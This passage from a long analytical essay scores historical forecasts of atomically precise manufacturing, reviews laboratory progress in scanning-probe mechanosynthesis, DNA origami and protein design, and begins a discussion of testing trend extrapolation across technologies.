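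Twenty years after Kurzweil's book, Richard Jones judged in Soft Machines that Drexler's version of nanotechnology "remains largely unrealised". Jones had listed six practical obstacles to it in 2005, and he didn't think researchers had made much progress on them since. Kurzweil's forecast of this technology for 2025 failed. He forecast superhuman AI for 2029, only four years later, and Jones accepts that AI has made huge progress, so Kurzweil's dates for the two technologies have fared very differently.

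The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, left a more detailed record. Phoenix said in 2003 that there was "very little doubt" it would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The Center also attached degrees of confidence to its dates and later revised them, as Treder recounted in *CRN at Five Years Old* (2008):

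| | Original forecast, 2003 | Revised forecast, by 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Might happen | by 2010 | by 2010 to 2015 |
| Likely (later "more plausibly") | by 2015 | by 2015 to 2020 |
| Almost certain | by 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

Between 2003 and 2008, the forecast moved back by about five years. In 2003 the "likely" date was 2015, 12 years away, and in 2008 the far end of the equivalent range was 2020, again 12 years away. If "almost certainly" meant a 95 percent chance, the Center should have been wrong about one time in twenty. It was wrong about both 2020 and 2025, though the second miss is hardly independent of the first.

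Treder was encouraged that other scientists' estimates were moving the opposite way, from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He took the narrowing gap as a sign that uncertainty was disappearing. But the estimates could converge without either group learning when molecular manufacturing would work. In 2014, Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone all told Open Philanthropy that transformative APM was still more than a decade away.

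Treder also acknowledged that the date mattered to the Center because, without urgency, its other positions might be only of academic interest. An organisation whose purpose depends on an early date has a reason to find the evidence for one persuasive, though his remark doesn't show that the Center deliberately shortened its forecasts.

### Forecasts that depended on a project

The interviews of 2014 and 2015 produced more careful forecasts, including two that came true. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) records that Marblestone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought risks from molecular manufacturing were extremely unlikely to arise in the next ten years. In January 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years.

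Forecasts that molecular manufacturing was more than ten years away were easy to get right. Someone who made that forecast every year from 1986 to 2016 would have been right all 31 times, without knowing any chemistry. It is harder to identify the decade when that forecast becomes wrong, and the history of APM can't yet show whether a method helps forecasters do so, because it doesn't include such a decade.

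Drexler added that a well-organised, properly focused research effort could possibly build nanofactories within ten years. Phoenix made similar conditional forecasts in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). He thought a secret government programme might take as little as ten years from its start. He also thought a well-designed project to get hobbyists and academics started might have a reasonable chance of building cubic-micron objects in five years, with machines that could not yet multiply exponentially. He estimated that spending on APM was about $1 million a year at the time. Nobody is known to have launched either project at the scale he had in mind, so his forecasts have not been proved wrong and might never be.

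Conditional forecasts can still be compared with each other. In 1992, Gore asked Drexler how long the work would take with generous support, and Drexler said 15 years. In 2015, he thought ten might be possible. The two answers differ somewhat in confidence, but taken at face value they imply that 23 years of laboratory work had shortened the remaining time by about five years.

### Roco's four generations

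Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation made the most influential staged forecast for nanotechnology as a whole. In *Nanotechnology's Future*, published in Scientific American in about 2006, he described four overlapping stages of "industrial prototyping and early commercialization".

Roco dated the start of the first stage, passive nanostructures, to after 2000. These are materials whose structure and function stay fixed, and his examples included zinc oxide particles in sunscreen and reinforcing fibres in composites. This stage happened, but it had already begun when Roco described it.

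Roco's stage of active nanostructures, which change during use, began in 2005. Roco suggested drug particles that release their contents only after reaching diseased tissue, and transistors made of single complex molecules. The medical part has partly come true. Jones describes a few cancer treatments based on responsive, self-assembling particles, and says this line of research matured with the particles that deliver messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. Single-molecule transistors have not become ordinary electronic components. Roco gave only a starting date, so we can't say whether the vaccines came early or late.

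Roco wrote that from around 2010 "workers will cultivate expertise" with systems of nanostructures. This prediction could hardly fail, since any active research group cultivates expertise. Roco's examples are more useful. One was guided self-assembly of nanoelectronic components into three-dimensional circuits. Manufacturers now sell memory chips with many stacked layers, which fit the three-dimensional part of this example, but they deposit and etch the layers instead of letting the components assemble themselves.

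The last stage, after 2015 to 2020, was molecular nanosystems, single molecules and clusters of molecules that act as separate devices. They were expected to be much faster than the proteins in a cell and to work in a far wider range of environments. If a laboratory demonstration is enough, chemists had arguably started this stage by 2016, when Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize for molecular motors. But if it requires industrial prototypes, as Roco's description of all four stages implies, it has hardly begun. The forecast also gave no date by which the stage had to begin, so it can't be shown to have failed.

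Roco also predicted that products incorporating nanotechnology would contribute about $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015. The measured contribution depends on whether analysts count the whole product or only its nanotechnology. For a $30,000 car with $50 worth of nanoparticle coating, the first figure is 600 times larger than the second. What counted as nanotechnology was also flexible. Drexler wrote in 2006 that nanotechnology research had grown partly through relabelling, as scientists who already studied small particles and thin films found that the new name attracted interest.

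Completing every stage on Roco's list would still not produce a nanofactory, because the stages describe what nanoscale products can do, not how to build large products.

### The 2007 roadmap and the chip trend

The roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute was about APM itself. The first of its three horizons covered tools that already existed in 2007. Chemists have since made simple artificial molecular machines that work in solvents, and how far these meet the second horizon depends on how much such a machine must be able to build. Nobody has made the scalable, solvent-free systems of the third. The roadmap's executive summary gives no year for APM, and its editors acknowledged "strong differences of opinion" among experts about the speed of progress.

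The summary gives a date only for when atomic precision would be needed. According to the summary, Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years, would require wider use of atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less", or by 2022. In 2022, chipmakers were still increasing transistor density with patterning methods that were not exact to the atom.

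*How long?* (2008), posted on a blog, uses the same kind of reasoning. It first gives the scientifically correct answer to its title, "I don't know". It then extrapolates the falling size and cost of computer parts and concludes that people would have to develop molecular manufacturing between 2010 and 2020 to keep the computer hardware revolution on schedule.

This forecast uses a trend in computers to predict when a different technology will arrive. It works only if the computer trend continues and molecular manufacturing is the only way to continue it. The second assumption was wrong, because the industry kept improving light-based patterning.

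In *Robert Freitas in Life Extension Magazine*, Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher and co-author of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, said that Moriarty was beginning experiments on tools for mechanosynthesis that Freitas and his colleagues had proposed. He expected this work, together with a research programme of their own, to lead eventually to medical nanorobots, "possibly during the 2020s". Three years of the decade remain, and no such robots exist. The experiments were one step in a long series. They tested whether a tool could make chosen bonds, but a medical nanorobot would also need power, sensors, a computer and a factory to build it.

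### Ten percent of the way in 35 years

The most explicit staged estimate dates from 2022. A researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field, who had done about nine months of full-time work on the subject, guessed that the world had come perhaps 10 percent of the way to APM in the previous 35 years.

The simplest forecast assumes a steady pace. If 10 percent of the progress takes 35 years, full development takes 350, which means it ends in 2336, counting from 1986. The researcher's median date was 2110, assuming the technology is feasible at all, though this was for a slightly broader category that includes any nanoscale manufacturing about as capable as consequential APM. To finish by then, progress from 2021 onwards would have to average about three and a half times its earlier pace.

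Acceleration can explain the difference. Suppose the pace of progress grows by a constant fraction *g* each year. The share of the journey completed *t* years after 1986 is then

0.1 × (e^(*gt*) − 1) ÷ (e^(35*g*) − 1)

which equals 10 percent at 35 years whatever the value of *g*. These are the results for a few growth rates:

| Yearly growth in the pace | Share complete by mid-2003 | Journey complete |
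|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 percent | 2336 |
| 1 percent | 4.6 percent | 2151 |
| 1.9 percent | 4.2 percent | 2110 |
| 4 percent | 3.3 percent | 2072 |

An annual growth rate of 1.9 percent, which doubles the pace about every 37 years, gives the researcher's median. But the guess of 10 percent fits every row equally well. Choosing between the rows would require knowing whether the world was 5.0 or 4.2 percent of the way to APM in 2003, and nobody can measure progress towards an unbuilt machine that precisely. The 10 percent is also very uncertain. At a steady pace, APM would arrive in 2161 if the true figure was 20 percent and in 2686 if it was 5 percent.

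The milestones the researcher cited don't show the acceleration that the forecast requires. Moving atoms with a probe had not improved very much since IBM's demonstration in 1989, and nobody had yet shown positional assembly with large protein structures, which may be the first step of the soft path. The researcher expected faster progress because a dedicated research field might form, a well-funded private project might start, or AI might speed up the work. These are sensible reasons to expect a date before 2336, but they aren't based on the record of progress. The researcher acknowledged this and described the median as made up and unstable.

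Robin Hanson's guess of one to three centuries is closer to what a steady pace would imply. In 2013, he estimated on Overcoming Bias that the world had come about 10 to 30 percent of the way to molecular manufacturing in 27 years. At a constant rate, the whole process would take between 90 and 270 years.

The 2022 estimate also included probabilities. The researcher gave complex APM about a 50 percent chance of being physically possible, and consequential APM between 5 and 25 percent. The broader category got 20 to 70 percent. Its chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI first (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) was 1 to 2 percent. The chance of its arriving by 2040 after such AI was

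0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03

where 0.16 is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, 0.5 is the chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and 0.4 is the chance that AI then delivers it in time. The total is 4 to 5 percent, and most of it depends on AI. Someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 80 percent, and changed nothing else, would get 16 percent for the second route instead of 3. The 0.4 should probably rise as well if the AI is likely to come early, because it would have more years to work before 2040. So this forecast can change a great deal without any news from a nanotechnology laboratory.

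Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have been far more optimistic. *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41 percent in May 2026, and *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 45 percent in April 2025. Consequential APM is by definition a kind of complex APM, so it can't be more likely. The prices are from different months, which might explain why the one for consequential APM was higher, but both markets had very few traders, so neither price is strong evidence.

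### The forecasts together

| Source | Year made | What was predicted | Date given | Method | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Results of assemblers sweep the world | 1996–2036 | End state and steps | Not yet; open until 2036 |
| Drexler, via Reason | 1992 | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 | Judgement about the end state | Missed |
| Drexler, via Foresight Institute | 1994 | Arrival of nanotechnology | 2004 and 2014 | Planning assumptions | Both passed; not true predictions |
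| Wired's five experts | 1995 | Molecular assembler | 2000–2025, mean 2011 | Judgement about the end state | Missed, in Drexler's sense of the word |
| Phoenix, via The Kurzweil Library | 2003 | Molecular manufacturing | Perhaps 2013, very probably by 2033 | Judgement about the end state | Not by 2013; open until 2033 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, via Treder | 2003 | Nanofactories | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | Judgement about the end state | Missed |
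| The same, revised | By 2008 | Nanofactories | Almost certainly by 2020–2025 | Judgement about the end state | Missed |
| Kurzweil, via Soft Machines | 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | End state | Missed |
| Roco, via Scientific American | About 2006 | Four generations of nanotechnology | From 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015–2020 | Staged | First happened, second partly; later two too loosely worded |
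| The same | About 2006 | $1 trillion contribution from nanotechnology | 2015 | Market projection | Depends on what counts |
| Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute | 2007 | Moore's law needs wider atomic precision | By 2022 | Trend | Chips improved without exact patterning |
| *How long?* | Posted 2008 | Computer trend requires molecular manufacturing | 2010–2020 | Trend | Missed |
| Freitas, via *Robert Freitas in Life Extension Magazine* | Undated | Medical nanorobots | Possibly the 2020s | Staged | None yet; open until 2029 |
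| Hanson, via Overcoming Bias | 2013 | Mature nanotechnology | One to three centuries | Staged | Open |
| James Burke, via Foresight Institute | 2013 | A nanofabricator for everyone | 2042 | End state | Open |
| Marblestone, via Open Philanthropy | 2014 | No risks from molecular manufacturing | Until 2024 | Judgement about remaining steps | Correct |
| Phoenix, via GiveWell | 2014 | APM from a secret state programme | As few as 10 years from its start | Conditional | No known programme |
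| Drexler, via Open Philanthropy | 2015 | No nanofactories | Until 2025 | Judgement about remaining steps | Correct |
| Researcher's estimate | 2022 | Advanced nanotechnology | 4–5 percent by 2040; median 2110 if feasible | Staged | Open |
| Manifold | 2026 | Complex APM | 41 percent before 2040 | Market | Open |

The forecasters who predicted stages had fewer outright misses, mainly because they committed to less. Roco gave no closing date for his later stages, and Hanson's forecast covers centuries that have barely begun. Those who predicted an end state usually named a machine and a year, so they could be proved wrong. The last column is therefore not evidence that counting steps works better.

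Lewis, who also described the science historian James Burke's prediction for 2042, wondered whether APM always appears to be about 20 years away. The forecasts fit that suspicion fairly well. Drexler's answer to Gore was 15 years away, the mean in Wired's poll was 16, Kurzweil's date was 20 and Burke's was 29. If forecasters had been tracking steady progress towards APM, the predicted wait should have shortened by about a year every year. The comparison is rough because different people made these forecasts, but the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology revised its own dates and its predicted wait did not shorten either.

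The table is also a biased sample, because people who took molecular manufacturing seriously were much more likely to publish a date for it. In Regis's article, the Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow compared nanotechnology to science fiction, and Calvin Quate, an electrical engineer at Stanford, said that Drexler was too far out to take seriously. Neither named a year, so their views can't be scored in the table.

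## Laboratory progress in placing atoms and designing molecular machines

Most of these forecasts were made after researchers had learned to place single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM, used a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. Eigler and Erhard Schweizer published the result in 1990, and anyone who saw the picture could reasonably have thought that building things atom by atom would soon be possible.

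A scanning tunnelling microscope applies a voltage between its tip and a surface about a nanometre away, which makes electrons "tunnel" across the gap. The current drops roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance, so it reveals bumps as small as an atom. If the tip moves closer, it can pull on the atom beneath it. Xenon sticks so weakly to nickel that Eigler could slide the atoms around without breaking any strong bonds, and they stayed put only because the surface was at about 4 kelvin (−269°C). A machine needs covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, to hold it together. Since 1989, work on the hard path has mostly been about controlling covalent bonds.

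### Breaking bonds with electrons, then with force

In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with hydrogen, then used electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. This left spots of bare, reactive silicon. Researchers can then let in a gas whose molecules stick only to those spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method has led to transistors based on a single atom. But the gas molecules land in random orientations, and the method has placed only a few elements truly precisely, including phosphorus and arsenic.

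In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a chemical reaction with a microscope tip. They stripped iodine from two molecules on a copper surface, pushed the remaining pieces together and joined them. Electrons from the tip still broke the bonds, and the molecules lay flat on the metal.

Researchers have been able to control covalently bonded atoms mechanically for more than twenty years. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of current, into silicon to remove a chosen atom and to put one into a gap. Five years later, the same laboratory swapped atoms between tip and surface at room temperature to write "Si" in a layer of tin.

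The tip was the weak point because nobody knew exactly which atoms were at its end, and those atoms could change during an experiment. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, complained in 2004 that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the tip instead of sliding across the surface. Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection therefore described a real problem in the laboratory, whether or not it ruled out nanofactories.

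### Ten months on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had meanwhile designed a tool on a computer, a small diamond-like cage with germanium atoms at two corners, which would hold a pair of carbon atoms and leave them on a diamond surface. The main difficulty was that the carbon might come away with the tool. This happened four times out of five in one early simulation, but a later, more detailed simulation predicted that the carbon would stay on the surface every time.

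Only an experiment could show which simulation was right. The Foresight Institute reported that Moriarty received £1.53 million for a five-year series of experiments on Freitas and Merkle's proposals. The team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. Silicon is easy to clean by heating, and a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for that repair, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. With such poor images of the diamond surface, nobody could test whether a tool had left carbon on it.

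Moriarty switched to silicon, where the team mechanically flipped pairs of surface atoms, called dimers, back and forth. This was good surface science, but it added no material. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to be assembling many complex structures at a time by 2023. Its calculations had covered the tool in detail, but the project stalled because it was hard to get a clear image of diamond.

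### Turning the microscope around

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, found a way around the problem of the unknown tip. In its *inverted-mode* microscope, the moving probe is flat and becomes the object being built, while molecules standing on the surface below act as the sharp tips. Barrera and colleagues use this setup to remove a hydrogen atom. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's papers. The first of these to report mechanosynthesis came out in December 2025.

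1. They etch silicon into a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. This blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat terrace of crystal tens of nanometres wide. They can reheat the same probe at least a dozen times. They then cover the terrace with hydrogen.
2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. Each tool has three legs that bond to the silicon, a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, and a pair of carbon atoms on top with an iodine atom as a cap.
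3. They scan the probe across the tools. An upright tool is much sharper than the probe, so the microscope produces an image of the probe's own surface. The operator picks a hydrogen atom in that image.
4. They activate the tool by raising the voltage until the iodine comes off, which shows up as a sudden jump of about 0.2 nanometres in height. The exposed carbon now bonds very readily to hydrogen.
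5. They line up the tool with the target, set the voltage to zero, move the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer together and pull them apart again. If a new scan shows no change, they repeat this 0.05 nanometres deeper.
6. When the image changes, they move the probe over an unused tool and take a second picture of the same spot.

With no voltage, there is no current to break the bond. At 4.4 kelvin there is also far too little heat to overcome the energy barrier, which is about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are further apart. According to the calculations, the barrier shrinks and then disappears as the surfaces approach, and the hydrogen moves across.

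It worked in 27 of 28 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. The tip problem is largely solved, since the tools are all the same molecule and the operator can check the probe's surface atom by atom. The most obvious remaining gap among the hard-path requirements in the 2007 roadmap is arrays of probes working in parallel.

### Adding carbon

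Building requires adding atoms as well as removing them. In May 2026 the company reported adding carbon atoms, the step at which the diamond project had failed, although it added them to silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The team first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon probe to make a landing site. They then brought the probe and an activated tool together at zero voltage until the tool's pair of carbon atoms bonded to one of the bare silicon atoms. When they separated the probe and tool, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over and bonded to the second bare silicon atom.

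They made an X out of nine such pairs. They also placed a second pair on top of one already there, which formed a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four atoms. Repeating this gave two four-atom chains side by side, built in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93 percent | 89–96 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 percent | 91–99 |
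| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92 percent | 81–97 |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84 percent | 68–93 |

In one of the most common failures, seen in 9 of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from nearby and kept its carbon. Another failure occurred only in the last step and produced the same wrong structure more than once, possibly because the tool bonded to the neighboring finished chain. If so, crowding is already a problem with eight carbon atoms.

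These success rates are higher than the calculated bond energies would suggest. When the operator pulls back, the carbon stays on the silicon only if its bond to germanium breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was slightly stronger than the silicon bond, at 5.200 electronvolts compared with 5.139, but in practice the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon.

The tool's success rate also depended on the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, which had no hydrogen to mark out a landing site. The tool donated its carbon in only 107 of 197 interactions, or 54 percent. (The two experiments had the same number of attempts by coincidence.) In many of the other interactions, it pulled out a silicon atom.

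The team then designed a tool to remove a silicon atom every time. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, so that the tool would hold its carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never donated carbon. These changes made an unreliable reaction very reliable, but that reaction removes material rather than adding it.

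These experiments bear on the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic review written for people interested in cryonics, concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are design problems and that nature does not forbid what Drexler proposed. That seems right for the reactions tested. Smalley's better objection was that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably. The company's list so far has four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, putting a carbon pair on silicon, and putting a carbon pair on another carbon pair. Smalley would probably have considered that very short, but it comes from one research programme with two closely related tools, so the list may well get longer.

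There is some room for doubt about what the researchers made, because they identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones and by how the tool's own images changed after a reaction. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) made the same carbon pairs in a different way, by firing electrons at gas molecules stuck to silicon, which makes the identification of the pairs more convincing. The four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before, has no such check. Its simulated image also contains a feature that the real one lacks, and Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution.

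### A thousand steps at 93 percent

If the four carbon steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four work in a row is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About three in ten attempts to build eight carbon atoms into two chains would fail. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, ten steps in a row succeed 48 percent of the time, a hundred succeed 0.07 percent of the time, and a thousand succeed about three times in 10³² attempts. Even a thousand steps would make something tiny compared with the single robot arm designed in *Nanosystems*, which has about 4 million atoms.

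To have an even chance of completing a thousand steps without repairs, a process could fail only about once in every 1,400 steps. The silicon-removing tool might be that reliable, but 163 successes in a row are too few to show it, because a tool that failed once in every 55 attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same record. Establishing the lower failure rate with the same confidence would take roughly 4,300 successes in a row.

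The obvious way out is to repair mistakes. The operator already looks at the site after each attempt, which is a big advantage over ordinary chemistry, where a wrong product simply mixes in with the rest. Suppose each attempt works with probability *p*, and the operator can restore the site after a share *r* of the failures and try again. The chance that the step eventually succeeds is

*p* ÷ (1 − *r*(1 − *p*))

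With *p* at 93 percent, the share of failures that the operator can repair makes an enormous difference:

| Failures that can be repaired | Each step eventually works | A thousand steps all work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 percent | 3 in 10³² |
| 90 percent | 99.25 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 99 percent | 99.92 percent | 47 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent | 93 percent |

A mediocre reaction would therefore be good enough if almost every mistake were reversible. In the one example so far, the silicon-removing tool knocked loose an extra atom and left it on the surface, and Blue and colleagues picked it up with another tool. They call this "a preliminary form of error correction". Other mistakes would need other tools. When a carbon tool takes the wrong hydrogen atom, for instance, somebody has to put a hydrogen atom back, but the company has reported adding only carbon pairs. The longest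 sequences on bare silicon were about five steps with the original tool and about ten with the redesigned one.

### Used tools, cold surfaces and one laboratory

Each tool works only once. After it donates its carbon, the operator moves the probe to a fresh molecule, and chemists made all of those molecules beforehand in ordinary glassware. This works for an experiment with a few dozen steps, but a nanofactory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second, and reloading is a reaction that can fail. The microscope also can't yet make any part of itself or its tools. The economic case for APM depends on machines that build more machines, and these results don't directly bring such machines closer.

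The process is also slow, partly because the operator scans the surface after every approach. If a complete step took ten minutes, a guess made only for illustration, a thousand steps would take about a week of continuous work, and each step would be about 600 million times slower than the rate *Nanosystems* gives for a single device. Software can reduce the operator's share of that time. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. But even with perfect software, the microscope's large actuators would still be slow.

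The need for cold may be easier to overcome. Thermal wandering grows with the square root of temperature, so a tool on the same mounting wanders almost nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 kelvin. The result at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is encouraging because the tool didn't miss even though it wandered more than four times as far as it would at 4 kelvin. But that tool removes atoms, and the carbon placements were all at about 4 kelvin. Every experiment also took place in an extremely good vacuum.

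These results also all come from one company. Everyone who wrote the June paper works or has worked there. The company has filed patents on aspects of the work and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics can ask for more of it. MacLean and colleagues confirmed the carbon pairs in the same laboratory. There is no particular reason to distrust the results, and they are more believable because the papers also report failures. Still, Biostasis is right to list independent replication among the open questions. Another laboratory would need the tool molecules, the probes and a lot of time.

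### DNA, molecular motors and designed proteins

The soft path looks much more successful than the hard path when measured by the number of objects made. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami. He mixed a long strand of virus DNA with a couple of hundred short strands. Each short strand sticks to particular places on the long one and pulls them together, so as the mixture cools, the long strand folds into a chosen shape, such as a smiley face about 100 nanometres across. One drop of the liquid contains billions of copies, while an operator on the hard path makes one object at a time.

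DNA lacks precision and stiffness. The short strands in Rothemund's shapes mark positions about 6 nanometres apart, roughly forty times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. DNA machines have still become quite sophisticated. In 2018 a group in Munich built an arm on a DNA platform that an electric field can swing to a new position within milliseconds, and in 2022 another Munich group made a DNA motor that turns up to 250 times a minute. An arm accurate to a few nanometres might carry a large molecule to the right area, but it couldn't target one atom rather than its neighbour.

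Chemists have also made much smaller machines. Ben Feringa made his first light-driven motor, a single molecule that keeps turning in one direction, in 1999. In 2013, David Leigh's group at Manchester made the molecular machine most like a tiny assembler. A ring moves along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them, and joins them into a short chain. It takes about 12 hours per amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds up to about 20 a second. The order is built into the thread, so a different product requires a new thread. Leigh's group later made a molecular arm that responds to chemicals the researchers add by picking up a cargo, moving it to another site and releasing it.

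Progress has been fastest in protein design, the ability on which Drexler's 1981 paper depended. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature. In 2023 Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, a program that generates new protein structures on request, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The same laboratory has designed protein axles and rotors that fit together, but heat turns them at random and they do no work. In 2025 it reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that split a chemical bond through a series of steps. Such an enzyme holds reactive groups in exact positions, much as Drexler wanted, but it acts only on molecules that drift into it and always carries out the same reaction.

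Drexler was right that people would learn to design proteins. The next step in his 1981 argument was that designed proteins would become machines that place reactive molecules at programmed positions, but as of 2022 nobody had shown positional assembly with large protein structures. After about 2020, the soft path made spectacular progress as measured by the quality of designed proteins, but hardly any as measured by positional assembly. Most protein designers want medicines and enzymes, which don't require a programmable arm, so there is no reason to expect the two measures to improve together.

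### Seventeen years without a published reaction

In 2022 Ben Snodin guessed that the world had come 10 percent of the way to APM, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, written for the effective altruism community. His remark that probes had progressed slowly since 1989 was a little harsh on the Osaka group but a fair reading of the published work. Within four years of his writing, CBN had published the reactions described above.

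The programme at CBN Nano Technologies ran for at least 17 years before its first paper on mechanosynthesis. According to an author's note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* by Damian Allis, one of the company's principal scientists, Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Brian Wang, an early investor in the firm, writes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that Jeremy Barton, who joined in 2009 to build up the experimental side, could not discuss results in public until recently. Wang is hardly neutral about the firm's importance, but his account agrees with Allis's dates.

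It is unclear how much of the 17 years was due to secrecy. The company may have removed its first hydrogen atom in 2015 and kept the result secret, or in 2025 and published within months. If the work was simply slow, publications are a reasonable guide to progress. But if the company withheld its results for years, the public milestones come late and the next ones may too, which would shorten the warning time between a recognisable milestone and the outcome it is meant to warn of.

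In July 2019 the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) publicly described a C$40 million contribution to a C$220 million project, using the term "atomically precise manufacturing". Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would last five years, which works out at C$44 million a year. Chris Phoenix had estimated in 2014 that all spending on APM was about $1 million a year. The press release said the project would be the first to carry out APM on a commercial scale, and that the company's own application would be fraud-proof security features. Five years from the announcement was 2024, and the company has since published results involving only a handful of atoms on silicon, so the announcement was good evidence that work was under way but not of how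 far it would get.

Snodin knew about the project. CBN and Zyvex, an American company that also works with scanning probes, accounted for most of the 2022 estimate of $10 million to $100 million a year in reasonably well-directed funding. But Snodin thought the hard path was not the most promising one, though surprises were always possible. Richard Jones had also preferred the soft path, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about probes. In this case, funding was a better guide than most of the opinions about which route looked best.

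Others missed the programme or didn't think it counted. Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort toward APM in 2015, when Nanofactory Corporation was at least seven years old. In 2023, four years into CBN's $220 million project, a computational physicist who had gone through the published work on diamond mechanosynthesis called the field "fairly dead" and noted that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard.

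This sceptic was partly right. The physicist had allowed that a new technique might revive the field, which is roughly what happened. Nobody at CBN has reported placing carbon on diamond, and the physicist's main argument was about the problems that follow placing the first carbon pair, which include placing the next one, keeping tools from sticking to each other, and supplying raw material and power. The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the rate of research in 2023, if they ever came. Moriarty, asked at the same time, said that no one had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with scanning probes. Two rows of four carbon atoms come only somewhat close to being a counterexample.

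Allis, who told Future Timeline (2026) about working on the theory "for over 22 years", saw the results as a vindication. As chemistry they are one, but they are harder to use in a forecast. A trend line drawn through the published milestones in 2022 would have been almost flat, while one drawn in June 2026, after three papers in six months, would have been very steep. The laboratory's actual rate of progress was presumably somewhere in between.

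Snodin expected a long period of development with clear warning signs before advanced nanotechnology arrived. That still looks likely, because many steps remain and most would need more people and money than a company can easily hide. But the first clear sign in this case was a government press release about funding, six years before the first reaction appeared in print.

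## Tests of trend extrapolation across many technologies

For technologies already on the market, researchers can test how well trend lines predict the future. In a method called hindcasting, they use only the earlier years of a price series to forecast the later ones, then compare the forecasts with the actual prices. This is fairer than collecting famous predictions, because every forecast follows the same fixed rule and nobody can leave out the failures.

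### Six rules and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six rules would have predicted past progress in 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data. The paper measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost, which ignores quality but allows very different products to be compared.

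Two of the rules matter most here. *Moore's law*, extended from chips to technologies in general, has cost fall by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *A* × e^(−*at*)

*Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to experience. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, cost falls by a constant percentage:

cost = *B* × (total units made)^(−*b*)

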